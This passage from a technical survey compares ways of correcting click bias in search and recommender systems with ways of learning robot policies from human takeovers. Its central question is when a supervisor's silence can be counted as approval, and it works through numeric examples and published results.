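EIL can't simply ignore silence, because it needs examples of good behaviour as well as bad. The same is true of a recommender system that predicts, for every user and item, the probability that the item is relevant. Saito and colleagues begin with the loss they would use if they knew the true probability of relevance, γ. Let δ₁ be the loss on a prediction if the item is relevant, and δ₀ the loss if it isn't:

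ideal loss = γδ₁ + (1 − γ)δ₀

They observe only *Y*, which is one for a click and zero otherwise. The chance of a click is θγ, so the average of *Y*/θ is γ. Putting *Y*/θ in place of γ gives an unbiased estimate of the ideal loss:

(*Y*/θ)δ₁ + (1 − *Y*/θ)δ₀

An unclicked item contributes δ₀, as if the user had rejected it. A clicked item contributes (1/θ)δ₁ + (1 − 1/θ)δ₀. If θ is below one, the weight on δ₀ is negative, so each click cancels some of the rejections that the unclicked items add.

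For the robot, unacceptable behaviour takes the place of relevance, takeovers take the place of clicks, and δ₀ becomes the loss for acceptable behaviour.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a silent stretch as acceptable | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of a takeover as unacceptable | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Weight of a takeover as acceptable | −0.11 | −2.33 |
| Total weight as unacceptable | 100 | 100 |
| Total weight as acceptable | 910 − 10 = 900 | 970 − 70 = 900 |

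Every silent stretch still counts as approval, even late in the evening, when 7 per cent of them are bad. Once weighted, the 30 late takeovers together subtract 70 approvals, exactly the number counted by mistake. Reading silence as approval is therefore harmless on average if takeovers are weighted correctly.

However, the subtraction applies only to the stretches with takeovers and leaves the bad silent ones unchanged. With squared error, the formula amounts to training the model to predict 3.33 for each late takeover and 0 for each silent late stretch. If the model can't distinguish between the 1,000 late stretches, it predicts their average, 0.1, which is correct. But a large neural network may be able to distinguish every stretch. It could then predict 0 for each silent fault and 3.33, an impossible probability, for each takeover. The negative weight is even more dangerous with a logarithmic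 loss, because the network can reduce the total loss without limit by predicting probabilities ever closer to 1 for the takeovers.

The method therefore depends on the robot meeting similar situations many times, and on a model that treats them as similar. If the robot nearly hits the tap with a glass and the owner doesn't see it, the method still counts that near miss as fully acceptable. Only takeovers during similar near misses could offset this error.

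Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius also give takeovers extra weight, though for a different purpose, and they use the same factor however attentive the supervisor was. Saito and colleagues analyse a recommender method that likewise multiplies every click by one constant, and find that its loss is unbiased only if every user sees every item. In the early-and-late example, multiplying by 1.67 would turn the 120 takeovers into the correct total of 200, but would put 150 in the early stretches and 50 in the late ones.

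Saito and colleagues tested their loss on a set of song ratings from Yahoo. The training data came from songs that users had chosen or that the service had recommended, while the test data came from songs picked at random, which makes the test fair. On a standard measure of the quality of the top five recommendations, their method scored 20.4 per cent higher than the exposure model of Liang and colleagues. For the less popular half of the songs, it beat the best alternative by 11.8 per cent, but it did worse than the exposure model when only the top recommendation among those songs counted. Saito and colleagues suspect that their propensities caused this, because they had estimated them from each song's popularity and used the same value for every user.

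### Large weights on few takeovers

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one log. Saito and colleagues show that each user and item adds

γ(1/θ − γ)(δ₁ − δ₀)²

to the variance of the total loss. The term 1/θ makes this large for items that few users see. For a simple count of unacceptable stretches, the variance is the number of stretches times γ(1/θ − γ). In the example, this gives the early estimate of 100 a standard deviation of about 10, and the late one 18. If the owner were usually out of the room and θ were 0.03, the standard deviation would be 58. The log would contain about three takeovers, each counting as 33 faults, so one takeover more or less would change the estimate by a third.

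Search engines can usually overcome this with more data, but robots get far fewer takeovers than search engines get clicks. Joachims and colleagues trained their live system on 7,192 clicks, a small number for a search engine. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into a backpack, the whole training run for Q-OIL contained 17 takeovers, and the run for the method they compared it with contained 36.

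The usual remedy is *clipping*, which replaces every propensity below a limit *M* with *M*. Setting *M* to one removes the weighting, and setting it to zero restores the unbiased estimate. Clipping always lowers the variance but undercounts whatever people rarely see. In Joachims and colleagues' simulations, the weighted algorithm did worse than the unweighted one on small datasets, and clipping reduced the gap. Saito and colleagues chose *M* between 0.01 and 0.1 by testing values on held-out data. In *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, Oosterhuis (2022) finds it surprising that most researchers in the field emphasize proofs of unbiasedness so heavily and then use clipped, biased estimators in their experiments.

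If ten of 100 stretches are unacceptable and θ is 0.03 for all of them, the log contains no takeovers about three times in four, and the estimate is then zero. A single takeover makes the estimate 33. The typical error (the root mean square) is 18. Setting *M* to 0.1 makes each takeover count as 10 unacceptable stretches and lowers the typical error to 9, but the estimate then averages 3, while the true number is 10.

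Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities, as clipping does, did little harm to their rankings, while underestimating them could do a lot of harm. For a robot, overestimating may be the more harmful error. In a search log, clipping gives a good page on the second screen less credit than it deserves, but in a takeover log it makes faults look rarer than they are, especially in the stretches the supervisor watched least. Engineers who want to know whether the robot is safe to leave alone would do better to treat those stretches as having no usable feedback.

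### Mistaken takeovers

So far the owner has interrupted only unacceptable behaviour. Suppose they also interrupt 2 per cent of the acceptable stretches they watch, perhaps because a movement looked riskier than it was. If they watch 90 per cent of the early stretches and 30 per cent of the late ones, with 900 acceptable stretches in each period, this adds 16.2 takeovers early and 5.4 late. Dividing the new totals of 106.2 and 35.4 by θ gives 118 for both periods, although the true number of unacceptable stretches in each is still 100.

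Search engines can often tolerate this kind of error. Joachims and colleagues prove that if users click on irrelevant results by mistake equally often at every rank, weighted clicks still put rankings in the right order. The mistakes add the same amount for every result, and the positions in a list of a given length always add up to the same total. For a robot, the right order may not be enough, because engineers also need to know how often the robot fails. The error becomes more serious as the robot improves. If only 1 per cent of stretches are unacceptable, the weighted count is 29.8 when the true count is 10, and two thirds of the takeovers are mistaken.

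The order can also be wrong if the rate of mistaken feedback changes, as it does in search because of trust bias and could with a robot because of distrust. Suppose a new owner interrupts 5 per cent of the acceptable behaviour they see in the first month and 1 per cent in the sixth, while the robot's fault rate stays at 10 per cent. Weighted takeovers per 1,000 stretches would fall from 145 to 109, and the robot would seem to have improved by a quarter.

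Reweighting alone can't generally remove such errors. Vardasbi and colleagues proved this for trust bias, and the robot example shows why. To turn 118 into 100, engineers would have to multiply by 0.85. If 1 per cent of stretches were unacceptable, they would have to multiply 29.8 by 0.34 to get 10. The right factor depends on the fault rate, which they are trying to find out.

The solution is to subtract the expected mistakes before dividing. As in the model of trust bias, let ε⁺ be the chance that a supervisor who is watching takes over from unacceptable behaviour, and ε⁻ the same chance for acceptable behaviour. The chance of a takeover is then

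θε⁻ + θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻) × P(unacceptable)

Mathematicians call a relationship of this form *affine*, meaning that its graph is a straight line that need not pass through zero. Vardasbi and colleagues' *affine correction* reverses it. Each stretch contributes

(takeover − θε⁻) / [θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻)]

where "takeover" is one or zero. In the example ε⁺ is 1 and ε⁻ is 0.02:

- early: (106.2 − 18) / 0.882 = 100
- late: (35.4 − 6) / 0.294 = 100

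This correction again treats silence as a label, though a weak one. Each silent stretch contributes −0.02, and these contributions offset the mistaken takeovers. The correction also needs a non-zero θ for every stretch, acceptable or not, which plain weighting does not. It is undefined if the supervisor is as likely to interrupt good behaviour as bad, because takeovers then carry no information about quality.

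The formula depends only on two products, θε⁺ and θε⁻, which are the overall chances of a takeover when the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and when it is acceptable. A fault that the owner saw and tolerated lowers θε⁺ in the same way as a fault the owner missed. Engineers who want only a corrected rate therefore don't have to separate inattention from reluctance, which is difficult to do with takeover models.

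However, the correction needs a lot of data. Vardasbi and colleagues simulated up to eight million clicks on rankings from two public datasets. With more than a million clicks, the affine correction beat plain weighting in every setting. With fewer, it did about as well or slightly worse. It also worked well when they estimated the trust and position effects from the same clicks, even though some of the estimates were inaccurate. Their results suggest that the amount subtracted has to be more accurate than the divisor. An error that multiplies every divisor by the same factor leaves a ranking unchanged, but it would make a robot's estimated fault rate wrong by that factor.

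### What these corrections can't reverse

Oosterhuis asks which kinds of click behaviour any correction of this sort could handle. The analysis covers every method that converts each click or missing click into a number, using only the circumstances in which the item appeared, and then averages the numbers. Plain weighting and the affine correction both do this, as do nearly all other methods in the field except click models.

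In given circumstances, such a method has only two numbers to choose, one for a click and one for a missing click. If *p* is the chance of a click, the average result is

*p* × (number for a click) + (1 − *p*) × (number for a missing click)

This is a straight line in *p*, so it can equal the item's relevance only if relevance and the chance of a click are also related by a straight line. Oosterhuis proves that otherwise the estimate remains biased however much data engineers collect. The line's slope and height may vary with the circumstances, but not with the item's relevance, because engineers would then need to know the relevance before they could estimate it.

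The cascade model passes this test because the chance that a user reaches a result depends only on the results above it. A model in which the user looks at the whole page and picks one result with probability proportional to its relevance fails. If the other results have a combined relevance of 0.01, a result with relevance 0.1 gets the click 91 per cent of the time, and one with relevance 1 gets it 99 per cent of the time. A supervisor who watches several robots and takes over whichever looks worst would create the same problem.

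Luo and colleagues' simulated expert takes over about 95 per cent of the time when the robot's action is bad enough to cross a threshold, and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If "unacceptable" means "beyond the threshold", the chance of a takeover rises linearly with the chance of an unacceptable action, as 0.05 + 0.90 × P(unacceptable). For a single robot, the affine correction can therefore recover how often the robot crosses the threshold. It can't recover how bad the robot's actions are, because the expert takes over equally often whether an action is slightly or far beyond the threshold.

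Korkmaz and Bıyık's probit model has a gradual threshold, which causes problems even for a yes-or-no judgement. Suppose the effort of taking over is 1, and half the robot's faults are minor, with a difference in value of 1, while half are serious, with a difference of 3. An attentive supervisor takes over for 50 per cent of the minor faults and 98 per cent of the serious ones, or 74 per cent overall. Dividing the number of takeovers by 0.74 gives the right number of faults. If retraining then removes all the serious faults and leaves 100 minor ones, the supervisor takes over 50 times and the corrected count is 68. The slope of the line has changed because the faults have changed, which violates Oosterhuis's condition. Engineers could estimate minor and serious faults separately, but only if something other than the takeover shows which is which. Otherwise they would have to remeasure the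 takeover rate for faults after each round of training.

Takeovers that follow stalled progress pass the test for only one of two purposes. To estimate how often the robot loses ground, engineers could use the two takeover probabilities that Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted, 0.599 when the robot is losing ground and 0.377 when it is not. The takeover rate then rises linearly with the share of steps on which the robot loses ground, with a slope of 0.222. The correction would count each takeover as 2.8 and each silent step as −1.7, and these large weights of opposite sign make the estimate very noisy. If the robot is losing ground a fifth of the time, engineers would need about 31 times as many steps as they would if they could observe the loss directly, even if the steps were independent.

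The model can't be used to estimate how often the robot swings a glass too close to the tap. The correction would have to divide by the slope, which is zero because a near miss doesn't slow the robot's progress.

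## Treating silence as unlabelled and learning from comparisons

Inverse propensity weighting can correct totals, but it still labels each unseen fault as acceptable behaviour. A second family of corrections changes the labels. Some treat a missing response as weak evidence or leave it unlabelled. Others drop absolute labels and learn only that one option was better than another.

### Confidence weights

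Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for a digital television service from four weeks of viewing records, covering about 300,000 set-top boxes. The records showed what each household watched but not what it disliked. Training on the watched programmes alone would fail, because a system could fit them perfectly by predicting that everybody likes everything. They therefore kept the unwatched programmes and gave them less weight.

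They assign each household and programme a preference *p*, which is one if the household watched the programme and zero otherwise, and a confidence

*c* = 1 + 40*r*

where *r* is the number of times the household watched it. An unwatched programme has a preference of zero with a confidence of 1, and a programme watched once has a preference of one with a confidence of 41. Training minimises the sum of

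*c* × (*p* − predicted preference)²

so an error about the watched programme costs 41 times as much as an equal error about the unwatched one. The predictions come from *matrix factorization*, which describes each household's tastes and each programme's attributes with short lists of numbers, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products.

To test the system, Hu and colleagues ranked all programmes for each household and checked the positions of those it watched for the first time in the following week. On average, these programmes were 8.6 per cent of the way down the list, compared with 10.5 per cent without the confidence weights and 16.5 per cent when ranking by popularity.

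Every unwatched programme gets the same weight, whether the household rejected it or never came across it. Hu and colleagues suggest that an unwatched programme on an obscure channel might deserve less confidence than one the household could easily have watched, but using a single weight made the computation much faster.

The robot version would count each silent step as weak evidence of acceptable behaviour and each takeover as strong evidence against it. Suppose the kitchen robot swings a glass close to the tap 51 times and the owner takes over once. With equal weights, the best single estimate is a 2 per cent chance that the swing is unacceptable. If the takeover has a weight of 41 and each silent swing a weight of 1, the estimate is 45 per cent. The true figure may be close to 100 per cent if the owner looked up only once, or close to zero if the owner watched all 51 swings and took over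 by mistake, but fixed weights give 45 per cent in both cases. Sirius has the same limitation because its weights depend on how common each type of step is, not on whether anyone was watching.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

*A Missing Information Loss for implicit feedback datasets* (Arévalo, Duque and Creatura, 2018) describes two extremes. Engineers can treat all missing responses as negative, which penalises items the user would have liked, or treat them all as unknown, which brings back the system that predicts everybody likes everything. The paper proposes a loss that penalises predictions near zero or one for a missing response and is almost flat in between, so that other users' behaviour determines the prediction. On three film and music datasets, models trained with this loss ranked items about as well as established methods while recommending popular items up to 20 per cent less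 often. For a robot, such a loss would prevent silence from ever counting as certain approval, but it would also discard real evidence when the supervisor had been watching closely.

*Positive-unlabelled learning* uses more of that evidence. It applies to data in which some positive cases have labels and everything else is a mixture of positives and negatives. In a takeover log, the positive cases are faults, takeovers label some of them, and the silent steps are the mixture. The simplest version assumes that every fault has the same chance *e* of getting a label. Engineers first train a classifier to distinguish takeovers from silence. Its output estimates the chance of a takeover, which equals *ue*, where *u* is the chance that the behaviour is unacceptable. Dividing the output by *e* therefore gives an estimate of *u*. They then enter each silent step in the training data twice, once as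 a fault with weight *w* and once as acceptable behaviour with weight 1 − *w*. The weight *w* is the chance that the behaviour was unacceptable despite the silence, which is *u*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *ue*).

In the late-evening example, the owner noticed 30 of 100 faults in 1,000 stretches of behaviour. Dividing the takeover rate of 0.03 by the share of faults noticed, 0.3, gives a *u* of 0.1, and *w* is 0.072. The 970 silent stretches then contribute 70 faults, which with the 30 takeovers gives the correct total of 100. Unlike the loss adapted from Saito and colleagues, this loss has no negative weights, so a network can't lower it by predicting impossible probabilities. But it doesn't identify which 70 silent stretches were faulty.

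If engineers don't know *e* but it is constant, the classifier still ranks behaviours correctly from least to most likely to be unacceptable. But *e* isn't constant if the owner notices a clatter more readily than a hairline crack, and then even the ranking may be wrong.

### Inferring whether an item was seen

Exposure Matrix Factorization, by Liang and colleagues, replaces the single weight with a separate one for every user and unclicked item. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It estimates how likely the user was to have seen each unclicked item, and then it re-estimates tastes and attributes using those chances as weights. For the first step, the chance that the user saw an item, given that they did not click it, is

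μ*d* / (μ*d* + 1 − μ)

Here μ is the chance of exposure before taking the missing click into account, and *d* is the height at zero of a bell curve centred on the user's predicted preference. A larger *d* means that a missing click fits that preference better.

Liang and colleagues give the example of a Radiohead fan who has not played some of the band's songs. Suppose the predicted preference is 0.9 for an unplayed Radiohead song and 0.1 for an unplayed pop song, μ is 0.5 for both, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.4.

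| | Radiohead song | Pop song |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted preference | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *d* | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Chance that the listener saw it | 7% | 49% |

The algorithm concludes that the fan probably never came across the Radiohead song, and gives its missing click a weight of only 0.07.

For the second step, suppose a single number describes the listener's taste for Radiohead, and the listener has played four of the band's songs and left four unplayed. If we ignore a small term that keeps the numbers from growing too large, the new taste is a weighted average of four ones, each with a weight of 1, and four zeros, each with a weight of 0.07. This gives 4 / (4 + 4 × 0.07), or 0.93. If the unplayed songs had full weight, it would be 0.5. In the next round, the higher taste lowers the chance that the listener saw the unplayed songs to about 6 per cent. The algorithm also updates μ for each song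 from the average chance of exposure across all listeners, so popular songs get a high μ.

The formula wrongly treats the height of a bell curve as a probability, although that height can exceed one. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the chance that the listener saw the pop song would therefore rise from 50 to 60 per cent because they did not play it, which makes no sense. Liang and colleagues report such increases for most of the songs that one Radiohead listener had not played, and interpret them as a sign that the listener had considered the songs and didn't want them.

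The method did slightly better than Hu and colleagues' uniform weights on three of four datasets of songs, scientific papers and places, and slightly worse on the fourth. The largest gain on a standard measure of ranking quality was from 0.149 to 0.159, for papers that people had bookmarked. Using the papers' topics to predict which ones each person would come across raised the score to 0.165.

For a robot, a yes-or-no version avoids the bell curve. If *r* is the predicted chance that a behaviour is unacceptable, and the owner takes over from every fault they notice, the chance that they were watching despite their silence is

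*e*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *er*)

When *e* is 0.5 and the owner does nothing, the probability that they saw the behaviour is 47 per cent if *r* is 0.1 and 9 per cent if *r* is 0.9. So if the robot leaves a glass hanging over the edge of the counter and the owner does nothing, the robot should conclude that the owner probably didn't see it.

The danger is that the robot's existing beliefs determine how it interprets new evidence. If it wrongly believes that the owner objects to plates at a slight angle, it will attribute each silence to inattention and be slow to correct itself. If it believes that swinging a glass past the tap is fine, it will give the owner's silence more weight and become more confident in its mistake. In a recommender, the behaviour of thousands of other users limits such errors. A household robot has one owner, so it would need data from other homes or independent evidence of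 attention, such as whether the owner was in the kitchen.

### Autoplay and skipping

Autoplay is the consumer feature most like a supervised robot, because both continue if the person does nothing. A skip counts against the song or video that is playing, just as a takeover counts against the robot's behaviour, whereas a click counts in favour of a result. A listener who lets a song play may like it, put up with it, or have left the room, so silence is not clear evidence of approval, though engineers may be tempted to treat it that way.

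Hu and colleagues faced this problem with televisions left on one channel for hours. They call it a *momentum effect*: the viewer probably wanted the first programme, but may be asleep by the fourth. They therefore multiply the viewing time of the *t*-th programme after a channel change by

1 / (1 + exp(2*t* − 6))

The third programme gets half weight, the fourth 12 per cent and the fifth about 2 per cent. These constants were chosen because they worked well in experiments, and nobody checked whether anyone was still watching.

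The discount is also weaker than it looks. In the television experiments, Hu and colleagues replaced *r* in the confidence formula with log(1 + *r*/10⁻⁸), because some viewing totals were very large. With this logarithm, cutting the viewing time of one complete programme by 98 per cent lowers its confidence by only about a fifth. Hu and colleagues report no results without the discount, so it is hard to tell how much it helped.

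For robots, the equivalent would be to give silence less weight the longer it has been since the owner did anything, such as assigning a task or handing back control, because someone who has just pressed a button was at least present. The constants would not transfer, because an owner can look up at a noise and doesn't necessarily lose attention at a steady rate. The starting point also differs, since a channel change suggests that the viewer likes what comes next, while a takeover suggests that the robot has just done something wrong, and the owner may watch more closely for a while afterwards.

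Skipping a song also takes one press, so a listener who is paying attention has little reason to tolerate a song they dislike. Taking over from a robot usually takes more effort, so an attentive owner's silence is weaker evidence of approval than an attentive listener's. Errors can also do more harm with a robot. A music service that counts silence from an empty room as approval plays another dull song, but a robot that does so may keep leaving glasses on the edge of the counter.

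### Clicked results against skipped ones

In their eye-tracking study, Joachims and colleagues treated a clicked result as preferred to the skipped results above it, a rule that needs no absolute labels. If a user clicks on the first, third and fifth of seven results, the third is preferred to the second, and the fifth to the second and fourth. The sixth and seventh are not compared with anything, because the user may not have seen them. *Query Chains* stresses that such a preference means only that the clicked result is more likely to be relevant than the skipped ones.

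The rule agreed with human judges about as often on the reversed lists (83 per cent) as on Google's own order (88 per cent). Another rule, that a clicked result is better than an unclicked one directly below it, agreed with them 84 per cent of the time in the first experiment but only 70 per cent on reversed lists. Joachims and colleagues explain that Google's order was usually right, so this second rule would have been correct 62 per cent of the time even for a user who blindly clicked on the first result every time.

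The skip-above rule has a different weakness, which Joachims and colleagues point out in their later work on ranking. It produces only preferences that oppose the order the user saw. An algorithm could satisfy all of them by reversing the list, and algorithms trained this way tend to do so unless engineers add something to prevent it. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* addresses this by randomly swapping neighbouring results, so that each one sometimes appears in the lower position.

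A later action can also show what earlier inaction meant. If a user clicks on nothing, rewords the query and then clicks on a result, *Query Chains* infers that the user would have preferred that result to the top two from the first search, since people usually look at the top two. Similarly, if an owner moves a fork to the correct compartment after the robot has finished, this shows that the owner's earlier silence was not approval, but a log of takeovers would not record the move.

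### Weighting comparisons by attention

Inverse propensity weighting also runs into trouble with comparisons. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?*, show that training a ranking algorithm to put clicked results above unclicked ones includes many comparisons between two relevant results, one of which the user never saw. These comparisons push down good results near the bottom of the page. Wang and colleagues' correction, *Propensity Ratio Scoring*, multiplies the loss on each comparison by

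propensity of the unclicked result / propensity of the clicked result

A comparison therefore counts for more if the user probably saw the result they didn't click.

For example, suppose that results A and C are each relevant to half of all users, independently of each other, and that everyone sees A but only 30 per cent see C. Since the two are equally good, a fair method would count as much evidence for one as for the other. In 1,000 searches, the totals are:

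| Method | C beats A | A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked beats skipped above | 75 | 0 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 250 | 425 |
| Propensity Ratio Scoring | 250 | 128 |
| Propensity Ratio Scoring, weights capped at 1 | 75 | 128 |
| Weight by the chance that the user saw the unclicked result | 75 | 75 |

In 350 of the 425 searches where a user clicked on A but not C, the user never saw C. Propensity Ratio Scoring gives these comparisons less weight, but it overcorrects and favours C. Wang and colleagues warn that large weights can make an algorithm reverse the original ranking, especially if that ranking was poor. They usually cap the weights at one.

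The last row is exact because it uses the 18 per cent chance that the user saw C given that they did not click on it. But that number depends on how relevant C is, which is what engineers want to find out. Wang and colleagues consider it too hard to estimate for every query, so they approximate it with the plain propensity, which is 30 per cent in this example. Exposure Matrix Factorization tries to estimate the exact quantity, but it relies on its own predictions to do so.

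Propensity Ratio Scoring beat inverse propensity weighting in tests with simulated clicks on three public datasets. On hundreds of millions of Gmail searches, it improved a standard type of ranking algorithm by 4.14 per cent, compared with 3.92 per cent for a rival method that weights clicked and unclicked results differently. When Wang and colleagues simulated strong position bias, correcting for it only in the unclicked results worked better than correcting for it only in the clicks. If the same holds for robots, then when a supervisor is inattentive, how engineers use silence would matter more than how they weight takeovers.

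The ratio is harder to transfer to robots. A search user chooses among results for one query, but a takeover and a silent stretch usually happen in different situations, so ranking one above the other may mean little. The comparison makes sense when the robot has two ways of doing the same job, such as carrying a glass along the edge of the counter or along the middle. Suppose the owner notices 90 per cent of faults early in the evening and 30 per cent late at night. If they take over on the edge route early in the evening and stay silent on the middle route late at night, the comparison gets a weight of 0.33. If the times are reversed, it gets a weight of 3.

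A simpler version weights each silent stretch by the chance that the owner was watching. In the early-and-late example, 80 of the 1,880 silent stretches are unacceptable, or 4.3 per cent. Weights of 0.9 early and 0.3 late reduce that share to 2.7 per cent. Some faults remain because, late in the evening, an unseen fault gets the same weight as good behaviour that the owner watched. If engineers knew which stretches the owner had watched, they could give those a weight of one and the rest zero, which would remove all 80 faults.

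### The robot's action against the human's

A takeover lets engineers compare two actions in the same situation. While the person has control, the robot's software can keep calculating what the robot would have done, and engineers can treat the person's action as better. Like the rule that a clicked result is better than the skipped ones, this method is one-sided. Every pair favors the person's action over the one the robot's current policy would have chosen, so pairs alone can't show which of the robot's behaviors are worth keeping.

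*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) presents PVP4Real, a method that turns each pair into two labels. It trains a network to give the person's action a value of +1 and the robot's intended action a value of −1. The policy learns to choose actions with high values and to imitate the person. In the 100-step kitchen episode, the owner's 21 steps would provide 21 such pairs.

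The 79 silent steps get no label of their own. Peng and colleagues describe actions that draw no takeover as compatible with the person's wishes, but they don't train the robot to imitate these actions because they consider the robot's actions unreliable examples. Instead, they train the value of each silent step towards the highest value available at the next step, multiplied by a discount, which passes information from takeovers back to earlier steps.

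Used alone, the formula can give a positive value to a step that should get a negative one. When the owner takes over at step 80, the best available action is the owner's, which has a value of +1. With a discount of 0.99, step 79 would then get a value of 0.99, even though the robot was drifting towards the cupboard door, and step 30 would get 0.61. The robot could learn that it is good to reach situations in which someone has shown it what to do, even if it gets there by making a mistake. Q-OIL keeps two separate value estimates to avoid a similar effect.

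The method still worked well in practice. Peng and colleagues trained a four-wheeled delivery robot to move along a corridor using camera images, with about seven minutes of supervision. In 20 trials of each task, it avoided a moving person 90 per cent of the time and made every emergency stop correctly. A policy that imitated the same amount of human driving succeeded in 45 per cent of the avoidance trials and 60 per cent of the emergency stops. A four-legged robot learned to follow a person through sharp turns in every trial, while the imitating policy always failed.

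These comparisons show that takeovers are more useful than ordinary demonstrations, but they don't isolate the effect of leaving silence unlabelled. A simulated driving test comes closer to isolating it because it includes EIL, which labels silence. PVP4Real completed more of the drives than EIL and needed less help from the expert. However, the simulated expert checked every action, so the test doesn't show how either method would perform with an inattentive supervisor.

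*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* tries to make sure that the supervisor sees an action before judging it. Its method, PHIL, uses a headset to show the operator the path the robot plans to take over the next 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. The operator can take over before the robot makes the mistake. The policy makes a new plan every ten steps, even during the takeover, and PHIL pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot then carried out. If *L* is the policy's imitation loss, which is low for actions the policy is likely to choose, the loss for a pair is

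−log σ(β[*L*(rejected) − *L*(carried out)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between zero and one, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. Training makes the rejected plan less likely relative to what the robot carried out. PHIL also keeps imitating the original demonstrations, which counters the one-sidedness of the pairs.

The researchers tested PHIL on four tasks with a real arm, using five episodes of corrections and 25 trials per condition. Averaged over several amounts of demonstration data, it succeeded 70.3 per cent of the time, compared with 44.0 per cent for HG-DAgger. But PHIL's operators had the preview and HG-DAgger's did not. Further tests, with the fewest demonstrations, separate the two changes:

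| Success rate | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, no preview | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| PHIL's pairs, no preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger, preview | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| PHIL's pairs, preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger, mixed data | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| PHIL's pairs, mixed data | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

Learning from pairs was much better than HG-DAgger on two tasks with the preview, but without it was no better on any task and slightly worse on three. This is plausibly because a late takeover begins with the person undoing a mistake, so the pair teaches the robot to prefer a recovery to its normal plan. The researchers counted 214 unnecessary recovery movements by policies trained with HG-DAgger on ordinary takeovers, and 21 by those trained on previewed ones. PHIL did very badly on the mixed data, which combined two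 previewed episodes with three ordinary ones, and the paper doesn't explain why. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so a difference of four percentage points is a single trial, but PHIL's drop on the mixed data is too large to be chance.

PHIL ignores most silent steps but uses some that come soon after a takeover. Suppose the kitchen robot's owner has control from step 80 through step 100, and the robot then continues alone. PHIL pairs the plan from step 80 with the actions taken in steps 80 to 109, and the plan from step 90 with those taken in steps 90 to 119. Of these 60 preferred actions, 28 are the robot's own. They count as good partly because the owner did not take over again.

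This silence is better evidence than most, because the owner has just looked at the robot's plan and let go of the controls. Like a click, handing back control shows that the person was there. PHIL therefore treats the last plan shown before the handover as accepted and never uses it as a bad example. It also treats every earlier plan during the takeover as rejected, which is less justified. An owner may keep hold of the arm after the robot's plan has become acceptable, because it is easier to finish the movement.

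The pairs also assume that the person's action was better than the robot's, but it often wasn't in Teegavarapu and colleagues' records. PHIL compares 30-step stretches, which may average out some poor individual movements. PVP4Real labels each step separately, so a clumsy correction gets a value of +1 even if the robot's intended action would have been better.

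## Estimating how closely the supervisor was watching

To weight feedback, engineers need to know how likely someone was to examine each result or notice each fault. Search engineers can estimate this because they decide where each result appears and log its position.

### Random swaps

Joachims and colleagues proposed a simple experiment for this, which Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, describe in detail. The search engine ranks the results as usual. In a random share of searches, it then exchanges the top result with the one in position *k* before it shows the page. Chance decides which top results move, so those that move are on average as relevant as those that stay. If they get fewer clicks, fewer users must have examined them:

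examination at *k* / examination at 1 = click rate after moving to *k* / click rate at the top

Result A from the earlier example is relevant to 30 per cent of users. Everyone examines the top position and 30 per cent examine the third. The engine leaves A at the top in 1,000 searches and moves it to third place in another 1,000. A gets 300 clicks at the top and 90 in third place, so the ratio is 0.3, which matches the share of users who examine third place. With this many clicks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.37.

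Without the swap, an engineer might compare A's 300 clicks at the top with C's 180 clicks in third place and get a ratio of 0.6. That is twice the true ratio, because C is relevant to twice as many people as A. In practice the estimate is usually too low, since search engines tend to put better results higher.

The experiment gives only the ratio between the rates at which users examined the two positions. If 80 per cent of users examined the top position, 24 per cent examined the third and A was relevant to 37.5 per cent, A would still get 300 clicks in the top position and 90 in the third. A ranking algorithm can work without the actual rates, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

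Swapping results gives some users a worse page, especially when the top result trades places with one far down. *To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) used simulations to examine a similar trade-off, between correcting old logs and learning by continually altering the rankings. Altering the rankings worked better when there was bias and noise. Correcting logs could produce better rankings when there was little of either, but it made rankings worse for users when clicks were very noisy.

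### Swaps between ranker versions

Agarwal and colleagues avoid new swaps with *intervention harvesting*, which uses swaps that have already happened. Most search engines have used several ranking algorithms, and these often put the same result in different positions. Suppose one algorithm ranks a scientific paper second and another ranks it fifth. If the algorithm for each search was chosen at random, then whether the user saw the paper second or fifth was also random, as in a swap experiment.

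No query has to occur twice. Engineers can work out where each algorithm would have ranked a given paper, then compare click rates in second and fifth place across all the papers that could have appeared in either. They weight the clicks to correct for differences in how many searches each algorithm handled. The algorithms must also have received the same mix of queries. A randomised trial ensures this, but a comparison of last year's algorithm with this year's may not.

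Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on a search engine for scientific papers, using three ranking algorithms and about 53,000 queries, half of which went to a swap experiment. The harvested estimates were close to those from the swap experiment and had narrower confidence intervals. The three rankings differed a great deal, with only 7 per cent of papers in the same position in all of them. In Google Drive's search, two algorithms gave the same top five results for three quarters of queries, but the harvested estimates were still close to those from a swap experiment.

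*Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the method to cases where a user's chance of examining a result depends on the circumstances of the search as well as the result's position. This would matter for robots because a supervisor's attention probably varies with the time of day and the task.

### Estimating examination and relevance together

Engineers can also try to estimate both quantities from an ordinary log. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses an approach in which two models learn from the same clicks. The relevance model weights each click by one over the estimated examination, and the examination model weights each click by one over the estimated relevance. Two-tower models instead fit both at once by adding a relevance score to a score for the circumstances.

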